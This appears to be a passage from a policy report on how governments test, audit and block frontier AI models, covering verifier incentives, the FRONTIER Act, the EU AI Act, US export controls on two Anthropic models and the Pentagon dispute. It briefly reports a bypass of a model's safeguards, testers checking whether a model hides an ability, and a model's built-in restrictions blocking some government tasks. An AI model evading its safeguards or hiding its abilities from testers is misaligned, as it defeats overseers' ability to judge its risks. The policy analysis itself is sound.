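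The act doesn't settle who pays. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, objects that under current proposals developers would typically both choose and pay their verifiers. A strict verifier would then lose customers to a lenient one. Bullock likewise thinks that under Illinois's AI law, auditors will compete to cause companies the least trouble.

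Both arguments rest on reasoning about incentives, but experimental evidence exists from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran a trial that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to pass a factory that broke the limits, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The effect may be weaker for AI, because judging a developer's precautions is harder than measuring smoke. Still, a government could easily fund verifiers through a levy on developers and assign them by lot. A body outside the ministry should run the draw, because otherwise a minister could send a friendly verifier to one company and a hostile one to another.

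LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money, so it has a reason to inspect carefully. This should work for losses an insurer can pay, but less well for a pandemic, because an insurer whose policy stops at $1 billion has no financial reason to care about the next $100 billion of damage. Insurance also does nothing about harms for which nobody can sue.

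The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that went to committee in July, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate and report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, which gives the developer no chance to soften the findings first. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored it.

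But the developer still picks the verifier. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct, so victims could not sue a verifier that was merely careless. Legislators who keep that immunity should at least take the choice of verifier away from the developer.

### Auditing developers against their own promises

Dean Ball has made two proposals for private oversight. In the earlier one, which *Liability for Misuse of Models* summarises, developers could opt in to certification by licensed private bodies and receive protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. In the simpler, later one, outside auditors would check whether each frontier developer keeps the commitments in its own published safety framework.

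An audit of this kind is hard to turn into censorship because its only standard is the developer's own document. The government doesn't write that standard, and the auditor doesn't decide how much danger is acceptable, so a minister can't add a question about the last election. The auditor's job is also fairly ordinary. If the developer's framework commits it to a biology test before every release, the auditor asks for the results and checks the dates.

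The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly audit. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The audit report must describe any material departure from the framework, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

A company that promises little will easily pass an audit of whether it keeps its promises. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's transparency law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. Audits could even make frameworks worse by discouraging companies from making specific promises they might later fail to keep.

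Fixing this means letting someone else decide what a framework must contain. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would write minimum requirements and review them every year. This brings back some of the official discretion that Ball's proposal avoids, but the bill limits it by defining catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. A chatbot's opinion of the president, for example, wouldn't qualify. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so these audits would offer little protection against a government that misused a model within the law.

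Ball's audit is one version of a broader idea, regulating developers instead of models. Rules for models must define which models they cover, usually by the computing power used in training. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. That threshold can miss a smaller model made dangerous by better training methods and include a large one that is harmless. Developers also update their models constantly, which leads to arguments about when an updated model counts as a new one. Some of the worst dangers come from a company's conduct, such as protecting its models poorly against theft or using them recklessly inside the company.

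Rules for developers can also exempt most people. The bill's audit duty applies to a company only if, over the previous three years, it had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The six-monthly assessment applies to companies with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion. No university laboratory comes close to either figure.

Rules aimed at large developers may miss a small company with a dangerous open-weight model. Supervising a whole company also exposes far more to officials than testing one product does, including the company's staff, internal debates and plans, all of which a government could use to punish it. A sensible division would use developer rules for security, internal use and audits, and apply capability tests to any model that might be dangerous, whoever made it.

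### How much a tester needs to see

The lowest level of access is sending the model queries and reading its answers. With the public version, this mostly tests the safeguards. To find out what the model can do, testers need a version with the relevant safeguards switched off, as they had for Zero Energy, along with software tools and enough computing time for long attempts. They may also want to give the model extra training, in case it is hiding an ability. The developer can do this on its own machines, following the testers' instructions. This much access is normally enough for a hacking test.

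An auditor comparing a company's conduct with its framework has to see internal test records and minutes of release decisions, and someone looking for a hidden loyalty in a model needs its training data. These files contain trade secrets and employees' private opinions. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers may require auditors to read material on the premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets but make a mistake harder to prove later, so developers should have to preserve whatever the auditor saw.

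The weights, or trained parameters, are more sensitive still. Anyone with a copy can run the model without safeguards and without the developer knowing. Capability tests seldom require a copy, and researchers who need to examine the weights to study a model's inner workings can usually do so on the developer's computers. An intelligence agency that kept a copy would have a hacking tool that no outsider could monitor, and thieves could steal the weights from the agency as well as from the developer. Cryptographic checks may eventually let testers confirm facts about a model while seeing less of it.

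User records show who asked the model what. Testers never need these records for a capability test, because they supply their own questions. An investigator may need them after an attack, but should get them through a warrant rather than from an evaluator.

The FRONTIER Act does too little to protect user records. It gives verifiers all the "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for their work, without excluding those records. A verifier checking how well a company detects misuse might reasonably ask for a sample of flagged conversations. The public report may leave out personal information, but the Attorney General can request the unredacted report and its supporting materials, and the bill sets no conditions on the request. A prosecutor could therefore obtain a journalist's questions to a chatbot without a judge approving a search. One added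 sentence could explicitly exclude identifiable user records, and verifiers could use anonymised or invented conversations instead.

### What European law allows

The EU AI Act gives a regulator strong inspection powers without making every model pass a government test. Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a category that it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must test these models themselves, including by trying to attack them, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

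The European Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office, and its powers over these models apply from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request anything from access through an ordinary query interface to the source code, but must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for its request. Developers that break the rules or refuse access face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fines.

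Unlike with the NSA's benchmark, a developer can read the rule, see why the regulator wants access and take the dispute to court. But the AI Office is still part of an executive, the Commission, though no single national government controls it. The Act also defines systemic risk broadly, to include negative effects on fundamental rights or "society as a whole". A future Commission could try to stretch those words to cover model outputs about migration or the euro. Legislators who copy the Act's procedures would do better to use a closed list of dangers.

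The confidentiality rules in Article 78 are more worth copying. Authorities may request only the data that is strictly necessary. They must protect trade secrets and source code, keep the data secure, and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. But the article doesn't affect anyone's duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law, so a national prosecutor may still be able to obtain information that the AI Office must keep confidential. How much protection remains depends on the country's courts.

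### Keeping, sharing and publishing results

The FRONTIER Act takes nearly the opposite approach to keeping records. Developers and verifiers must hold unredacted assessment reports and the supporting materials for at least five years, and the bill sets no date for deleting them. A court may need these records to decide whether a test was fair, but a later government would also inherit everything in them. A law can address both concerns by setting different rules for different records. Testers should keep their instructions, scores and reasons for years, since reviewers need them. They should delete copies of models, and any working attacks the models produced, once the period for disputing a result has ended. If they receive user records by accident, they should delete them at once and record the deletion.

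Rules on sharing with intelligence services should distinguish warnings about a model from access to it. Testers who discover that a model can break a widely used program have to tell the people who maintain it, and they may have good reason to tell the NSA. Neither the maintainers nor the NSA need the model to act on the warning. Executive Order 14409 makes government access to models subject to "appropriate" limits on use and disclosure, but the framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA may use a model for its own operations while testing it. Defense One (2026) reported in September that the agency was already using AI in its daily work. A statute should restrict access granted for testing to testing only, and an intelligence service that wants to use the model can negotiate a contract, as other customers do.

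The FRONTIER Act has one suitably narrow rule on giving information to the police. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must report it to law enforcement within 24 hours. Outside such emergencies, police should need a judge's approval to get material from a test. The tester should log the recipient and reason for every transfer, and an independent body should read the log and publish the totals each year. Without a log, a gradual change from one emergency transfer a year to weekly police requests could go unnoticed.

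Publication is the easiest protection for a hostile government to remove, so the law should set a deadline for it. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to explain the redactions in their public reports. But only officials can ask for a review of a redaction, and the government's copies are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. A reporter who suspected a company of hiding an embarrassing result as a "trade secret" would have no way to challenge the redaction. Outsiders should be able to take such a dispute to a judge who can read the full text in private.

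Government testers also need a deadline. A rule could require an agency to publish its method, the score and its conclusion within, say, 60 days, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. A minister who wanted longer would have to sign a public notice giving the reason and a new date. If somebody did order CAISI to stop publishing, such a rule would have forced them to do so openly.

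## Giving a government the power to block a model

An agency that finds a dangerous model can publish a warning, but the developer may release the model anyway. To prevent that, a government needs the power to block or suspend releases. In June 2026 the United States used such a power without a law written for the purpose. The episode is the best evidence so far of how a democracy blocks a model and what goes wrong when officials improvise.

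### The order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review and the NSA's classified benchmark. Under the White House text, the government gets access for the 30 days before a model's release to "other trusted partners". The public might therefore wait longer than the 30 days that news reports often describe.

The order's clause against mandatory licensing covers only the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under existing laws, including export law. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected within a week that the order relied on broad executive discretion and was an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

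### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

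Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China and does not publish them. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that the department used this letter to threaten "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

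Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's case as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the problem, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export controls as a reluctant last resort. If his account is accurate, officials had good reason to act quickly, because an ordinary rulemaking would have taken months while the model stayed on sale.

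Anthropic disagreed about the facts. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern and the government had supplied only verbal evidence. The company said the bypass had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. It later reported that every model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and several of its own older models, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. If so, suspending Fable took little away from attackers. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, with a lot of money at stake, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. A person close to the company told Freifeld and Shepardson that officials had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

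On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and public access returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their research. These promises are voluntary, but another developer could reasonably see them as part of what it takes to get a model back.

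### OpenAI's limited release

While the Anthropic dispute was still going on, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. The source denied that the administration was suddenly becoming more heavy-handed.

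The limited release began on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the government had to clear customers before they could use the model. In its launch statement, quoted by Mayer Brown, OpenAI said only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. These accounts leave it unclear whether OpenAI could choose the customers itself or needed the government's approval for them.

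CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light", and GPT-5.6 went on general release the next day. A White House official rejected that description: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that timing was entirely up to the companies.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He approved of government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

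### The August framework

In early August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the order had called for. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but Axios found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), keeping the framework private left allied governments and companies outside the programme guessing. Axios also reported that officials presented the final text to companies in the programme at a meeting where nobody could scan or photograph it, so some participants were relying on memory. The text included no process for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents that a model causes before its release.

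The framework leaves out open models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that it expressly does not restrict them after release. A voluntary American programme could never have covered the leading Chinese open models anyway. Still, leaving out open models is odd from a safety standpoint, because an open release is the only kind nobody can undo.

The government had still not published the framework on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed questions that outsiders could not answer about it, including whether a company in the programme may share its model with foreign governments. A developer with a strong new model therefore faces a voluntary review under an unpublished framework, backed by an export-control agency that has already acted once. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs that agency, told a House committee in July that companies now know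 there are "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's pathway (S&P Global, 2026).

### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner also wrote the fullest version of the charge, in the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government now sets the standards for the strongest models and decides who gets them early and when the public may have them. In his view, the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. He imagines the president making the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee, or holding back a model while a rival company in which the president's family had invested released its own. Conner concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against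 Mythos and that the action may have been legitimate.

The charge of de facto licensing is correct for closed models near the frontier. The government replies that its order forbids licensing and that testing is voluntary, but its own officials have weakened that reply. When the controls on Fable ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A lawyer who had read that post and heard Kessler's testimony would advise a client to wait for approval.

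The security reasons may still have been true, since a government can build a licensing system out of genuine concern about hacking. There is no evidence that American officials demanded political changes to a model's answers, as Chinese regulators do, but the secrecy makes such demands hard to rule out. Altman's "many changes" may all have been security fixes, but nobody outside the talks can check.

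### What remains unknown about the motive

Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company after it refused some military uses of its models. Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, celebrated the export controls. EFF, an American digital-rights group, objects that other models with similar hacking abilities faced no export controls, but it leaves open whether the government meant to punish Anthropic or chose a misguided security measure.

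Several facts fit a security motive better. The warning came from Amazon, which had little reason to invent a problem because it was a major investor in Anthropic. Officials also restrained OpenAI two weeks later, and they lifted the controls on Anthropic after it improved its safeguards.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. Kessler later testified that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter because the rules did not require it. He said CAISI was responsible for the assessment work. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily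 strong. The public accounts do not show whether CAISI recommended the suspension, which other models officials compared with Fable, or whether officials discussed the Pentagon dispute.

Those gaps matter because officials can have two motives at once. They might find a real flaw in a company's product and punish the company more severely because they dislike it. To detect this, an outsider would need to know the threshold and see the results for comparable models.

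### Whether using a model is an export

American export law covers technology as well as goods, and it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein thinks a model's weights fit these rules best. But a Fable customer sends questions to Anthropic's computers and gets answers, without ever receiving the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that access to the model counts as an export. Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology does not release it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Mayer Brown cites three similar official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. This suggests that House members didn't think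 Commerce already had the power.

Commerce's best reply is that repeated access does transfer something of value, because a foreign laboratory can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay answers that engineers can also reconstruct source code from finished software, with difficulty, yet the rules on release to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished software. The letter's scope is even harder to defend, because the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries but applied to a nurse in Canada. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* says the difficulty arose because the rules were written for separate transfers from one party to another, and Commerce was applying them to a service that is always available.

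Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later. Such a suspension can cost a company weeks of sales and end before any judge has ruled on it, so a right to sue afterwards gives a developer little protection. Passing the Remote Access Security Act would settle whether Commerce may control access, but Congress would still have to decide when a model is dangerous enough to justify that control.

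### The lesson of film censorship

American courts have dealt with approval schemes before. In the early 1960s, Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in Baltimore without submitting it, and the state convicted him, although it conceded that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It did not forbid film boards, but it required three protections:

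1. The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it does.
2. Within a short, fixed period the censor must either approve the film or go to court. Any restraint before the ruling may only preserve the existing situation.
3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

The justices had seen how long cases could take without deadlines. In one Maryland case, the first court ruling took four months, and the film's makers waited six months for the appeal court to rule in their favor. In a 1971 case about photographs that customs officers had seized, the Court gave the government 14 days to go to court and required the case to end within 60 days.

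*Freedman* applies to the censorship of speech, and there is no settled rule for when an AI model counts as speech. A judge could see an order blocking a model because of its hacking ability as the control of a dangerous tool. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court excused a city from the full *Freedman* procedure because its permits for park events did not depend on what anyone would say there. A capability test is arguably neutral in a similar way. But if an agency withheld approval until a model changed its answers about an election, it would be acting much like the Maryland board, and the case for applying *Freedman* would be strong.

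Legislators can adopt the three protections even where the Constitution does not require them. An AI agency can bear the burden of proof as a film censor did, but it has to predict what strangers will do with a model, while the censor could judge what was on the screen. The agency can therefore reasonably be required to prove that the model has a dangerous ability and that the safeguards fail to contain it, but not that a particular attack will follow. The time limits should also be longer, because a board could watch a film in an evening and CAISI's extra work on GPT-5.6 took most of two weeks. Thirty days is a fair limit for a model, though it would be a long time to hold a film.

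### The encryption cases

Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit is closer to the events of June 2026 because it eventually challenged the same export rules that Commerce used against Anthropic. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the text programmers write and read. The State Department told him he needed the kind of licence required to export weapons. He sued in 1995, with EFF's support, and a federal judge ruled that source code was speech. The government then moved encryption to the Commerce Department's rules, and Bernstein challenged those too.

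In May 1999, two of three appeals judges applied *Freedman* and found the Commerce rules unconstitutional when applied to encryption source code. Officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason of national security or foreign policy. The rules set no firm deadline once an application reached the president, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

The decision has less legal force than its fame suggests, because the appeals court withdrew it later that year so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the rules. EFF concludes from this history that "code is speech", while Tech Policy Press describes it as settling that the government can control intangible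 code. Both are partly right, since the courts protected code as expression without giving everyone a right to export it.

The principle covers some AI releases better than others. The 1999 Bernstein decision concerned text that programmers use to explain ideas to one another and did not extend to finished software. Nobody reads a model's billions of weights for the ideas in them. A researcher who publishes an open-weight model along with its code and a paper has a fair claim to protection under Bernstein. A company selling access to a closed model publishes no code, so it would have to argue that the model's answers are speech or that its customers have a right to receive them.

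The faults the judges found are more useful to someone drafting a statute than the principle is. Lutnick's letter repeated some of them. It went to Anthropic privately, relied on a standard of "unacceptable risk" that officials assessed themselves, and required the company to get permission when the government should have had to prove its case.

### What the proposed laws would change

Anthropic (2026) published a framework for legislation in the same month. It is a menu of options more than a finished bill, but it can be compared with the letter on each point that a blocking law has to settle:

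| | Commerce's letter of 12 June | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two named models | Models trained with over 10^25 operations, from developers with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |
| Risks | Use by foreign military intelligence | Biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that worsens these |
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | An agency, or a court at the agency's request |
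| What the government must show | An "unacceptable risk", on its own assessment | One of four listed violations |
| Duration | Until Commerce lifts it | Until the developer corrects the violation; emergency measures end unless a court upholds them |
| Appeal | An ordinary lawsuit | Fast-track court review |
| Disclosure | None required | Test summaries, six-monthly risk reports and the evaluator's review |

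Three of the four violations are procedural: the developer did not publish the required reports, used an unqualified or biased evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. The fourth is a finding, in the developer's own risk assessment or by the independent evaluator, that the developer's models pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. One option would bar the agency from acting on its own view of the danger and require it to treat equally capable models alike. A minister who disliked a company could then not block its models unless an outside evaluator found a problem.

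The drawback of this protection is that if the agency can act only on an evaluator's finding, a lenient evaluator can prevent it from acting at all. The framework's suggestions of pooled funding and random assignment of evaluators are therefore essential to the blocking power, though it presents them as optional. The fourth violation also concerns models "as deployed", so a literal version would let the agency act only after a dangerous model had been released. That may be soon enough for a closed model, but it would be too late for an open-weight one.

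In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and that evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft's standard for blocking a model is narrower than the June framework's, because a risk can be significant for months before it is imminent.

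OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model if CAISI misses its deadline. This follows the spirit of *Freedman*, because officials could not ban a model by doing nothing. But an understaffed agency could miss deadlines and let dangerous models through. A better rule would send the case to a judge when the deadline passes, and the judge could allow one short extension if the testers had already found something alarming.

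The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on licensed verifiers. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The bill's threshold for computing power is ten times Anthropic's. Its definition of catastrophe sets minimum figures for casualties and damage, and resembles the Californian definition that Anthropic recommends. These minimums would help a judge, who could ask how a model might plausibly cause harm on that scale and dismiss a case based on the model's embarrassing answers.

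The Center for American Progress considers the AI Kill Switch Act another early attempt to deal with the problem. The Center wants any law to allow only temporary restrictions, require disclosure, provide access to the courts and perhaps let Congress overturn the restrictions. Congressional action would be slow, but it would help if a president kept citing new emergencies.

### One contested release under two proposals

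Suppose a company releases a closed model on day 1. On day 3 a security firm tells the government that ordinary users can get the model to attack hospital networks. The company answers that older models can do the same. The table shows how the dispute would proceed under Anthropic's June framework, with its court and evaluator safeguards in effect, and under the October draft. The dates and rulings are invented, since neither proposal sets a timetable.

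| Day | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The agency cannot act on its own assessment, so it asks the evaluator to look | Government lawyers begin to gather evidence |
| 5 | The evaluator tests the model against older ones | The government asks a court to suspend the model |
| 7 | Testing continues, and the model stays on sale | The judge refuses, because nobody has shown that an attack is near |
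| 9 | The evaluator finds a significant risk, and the agency sues | The model stays on sale |
| 10 | The judge orders a temporary suspension | The model stays on sale |
| 15 | The company installs a better filter, and the evaluator tests it | Police find a gang using the model against a hospital, and the government returns to court |
| 16 | The evaluator confirms that the filter works | The judge suspends the model |
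| 18 | The judge lifts the suspension | The company starts work on a filter |

The June framework takes a week to stop the model, and nearly all of that is spent waiting for the evaluator. It would take much longer if the evaluator's next review were months away, so a statute should let the agency order an urgent one. The October draft gets the government into court sooner, but the government has no case until somebody is about to be hurt. However, if the company was right about the older models, the October draft would have spared it a needless suspension in the first week, while the June framework would have done so only if the evaluator made the comparison properly.

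If the company had published the weights on day 1, neither proposal would have helped, because attackers would have had copies before the security firm made its call. A blocking power that covers open-weight models therefore has to begin before release, with a duty on developers to notify the agency a few weeks ahead. The speech argument is also strongest for these models, because publishing weights is closer to what Bernstein wanted to do than selling access is. The duty should therefore apply only to models that exceed a published capability threshold, and the developer should be free to publish if the government has not gone to court by the end of the notice period.

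### A short emergency order

A week is too long if a model is already helping someone attack a power grid. Court review costs time, and it can also force the government to reveal how it learned of an attack. The usual answer in American law is a temporary order. A federal judge can issue one without hearing the other side if irreparable harm would otherwise come first, and it normally expires after 14 days. An AI statute could allow the agency a few days' head start on the judge:

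1. A named official signs an order that identifies the danger, from a closed list, and the evidence for it. The official sends it to the company and a court at once and announces publicly that it exists.
2. Within 72 hours a judge hears both sides, with security-cleared lawyers for the company if the evidence is secret. If the judge has not upheld the order by then, it ends.
3. A judge who upholds the order may extend it to 14 days, while an evaluator whom neither side chose repeats the test.
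4. The government must prove its case at a full hearing by day 30. If it fails, it cannot issue another order on the same evidence.

Under these rules, Lutnick could still have ordered the suspension on that Friday evening in June. By Monday evening, a judge would have heard Amazon's findings and Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same. The judge might have upheld the suspension, but Anthropic would then at least have known what it had to fix. Instead, the two sides argued these points in blog posts and private meetings.

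Under the 72-hour limit, a judge who misunderstands the evidence could put a dangerous model back on sale, so judges would need technical advisers on call. But a suspension can also make people less safe. EFF notes that cybersecurity experts objected to losing the best tools for finding flaws before attackers do. Rasser (2026) argues for remedies in proportion to the problem in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. An emergency order should therefore go no further than the danger requires. Anthropic's new filter passes blocked requests to an older model. An order could have required this for hacking requests while everyone else went on working.

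A hostile official could still abuse a three-day order by suspending a popular model on the weekend before an election, or a company's main product just before its stock-market listing, and letting the order lapse before anyone had tested his evidence. He would have to name a danger from the closed list, such as hacking or biological weapons, and the duty to treat equal models equally would require him to suspend his friends' products too. The statute could require a judge's advance approval for a second order against the same company within a year. It should also let the company recover its losses if a court finds that the official acted in bad faith.

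## Limiting pressure and retaliation outside the testing rules

A testing law can leave developers exposed to government pressure even if it limits the testing agency to a closed list of dangers and sends the agency's blocking orders to a judge. These limits bind the agency, but not the general who buys the developer's software, the prosecutor who can open an investigation, or the minister who can declare a company a security risk. A president who can't get a model changed through the testers can turn to one of these officials instead. The US government has already used purchasing rules to influence models' output, and export rules to take two models off the market.

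The best-documented case is the Pentagon's 2026 decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute was about how the military could use a model, not about a safety test, but the same methods would work against a developer that refused to change its chatbot's answers.

### The contract dispute

The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and attacks targets by itself. The Pentagon knew about these limits when it gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025,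 an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for surveillance. A Pentagon spokesman denied that the department wanted mass surveillance or weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected to a supplier setting the limits.

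On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. If he refused, Hegseth would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is indispensable.

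Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the changeover. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department. Civilian agencies, such as the Treasury and the housing finance regulator, also stopped using Claude within days.

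### The Pentagon's argument

A government must be able to choose its suppliers and the terms on which it buys. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another supplier. But the Pentagon also argued that its contractors could not safely use Anthropic as a supplier.

The dispute was partly about control during a war. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, testified that its leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a restriction. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in one military operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. A commander would have good reason to worry about either. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on this ground. Thayer argues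 that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

The rest concerned the technology. Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain values, so a contract cannot guarantee that the model will do everything the contract permits. Restrictions inside Claude had already stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. In at least one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

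These are good reasons to buy another model and to keep Claude out of weapons systems, but they don't explain the ban on the boot company. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for that ban. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

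The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Congress should decide the underlying questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons. That would address the Pentagon's fair complaint that unelected executives are setting military policy, and make the limits of "all lawful uses" clearer.

### Two statutes and two courts

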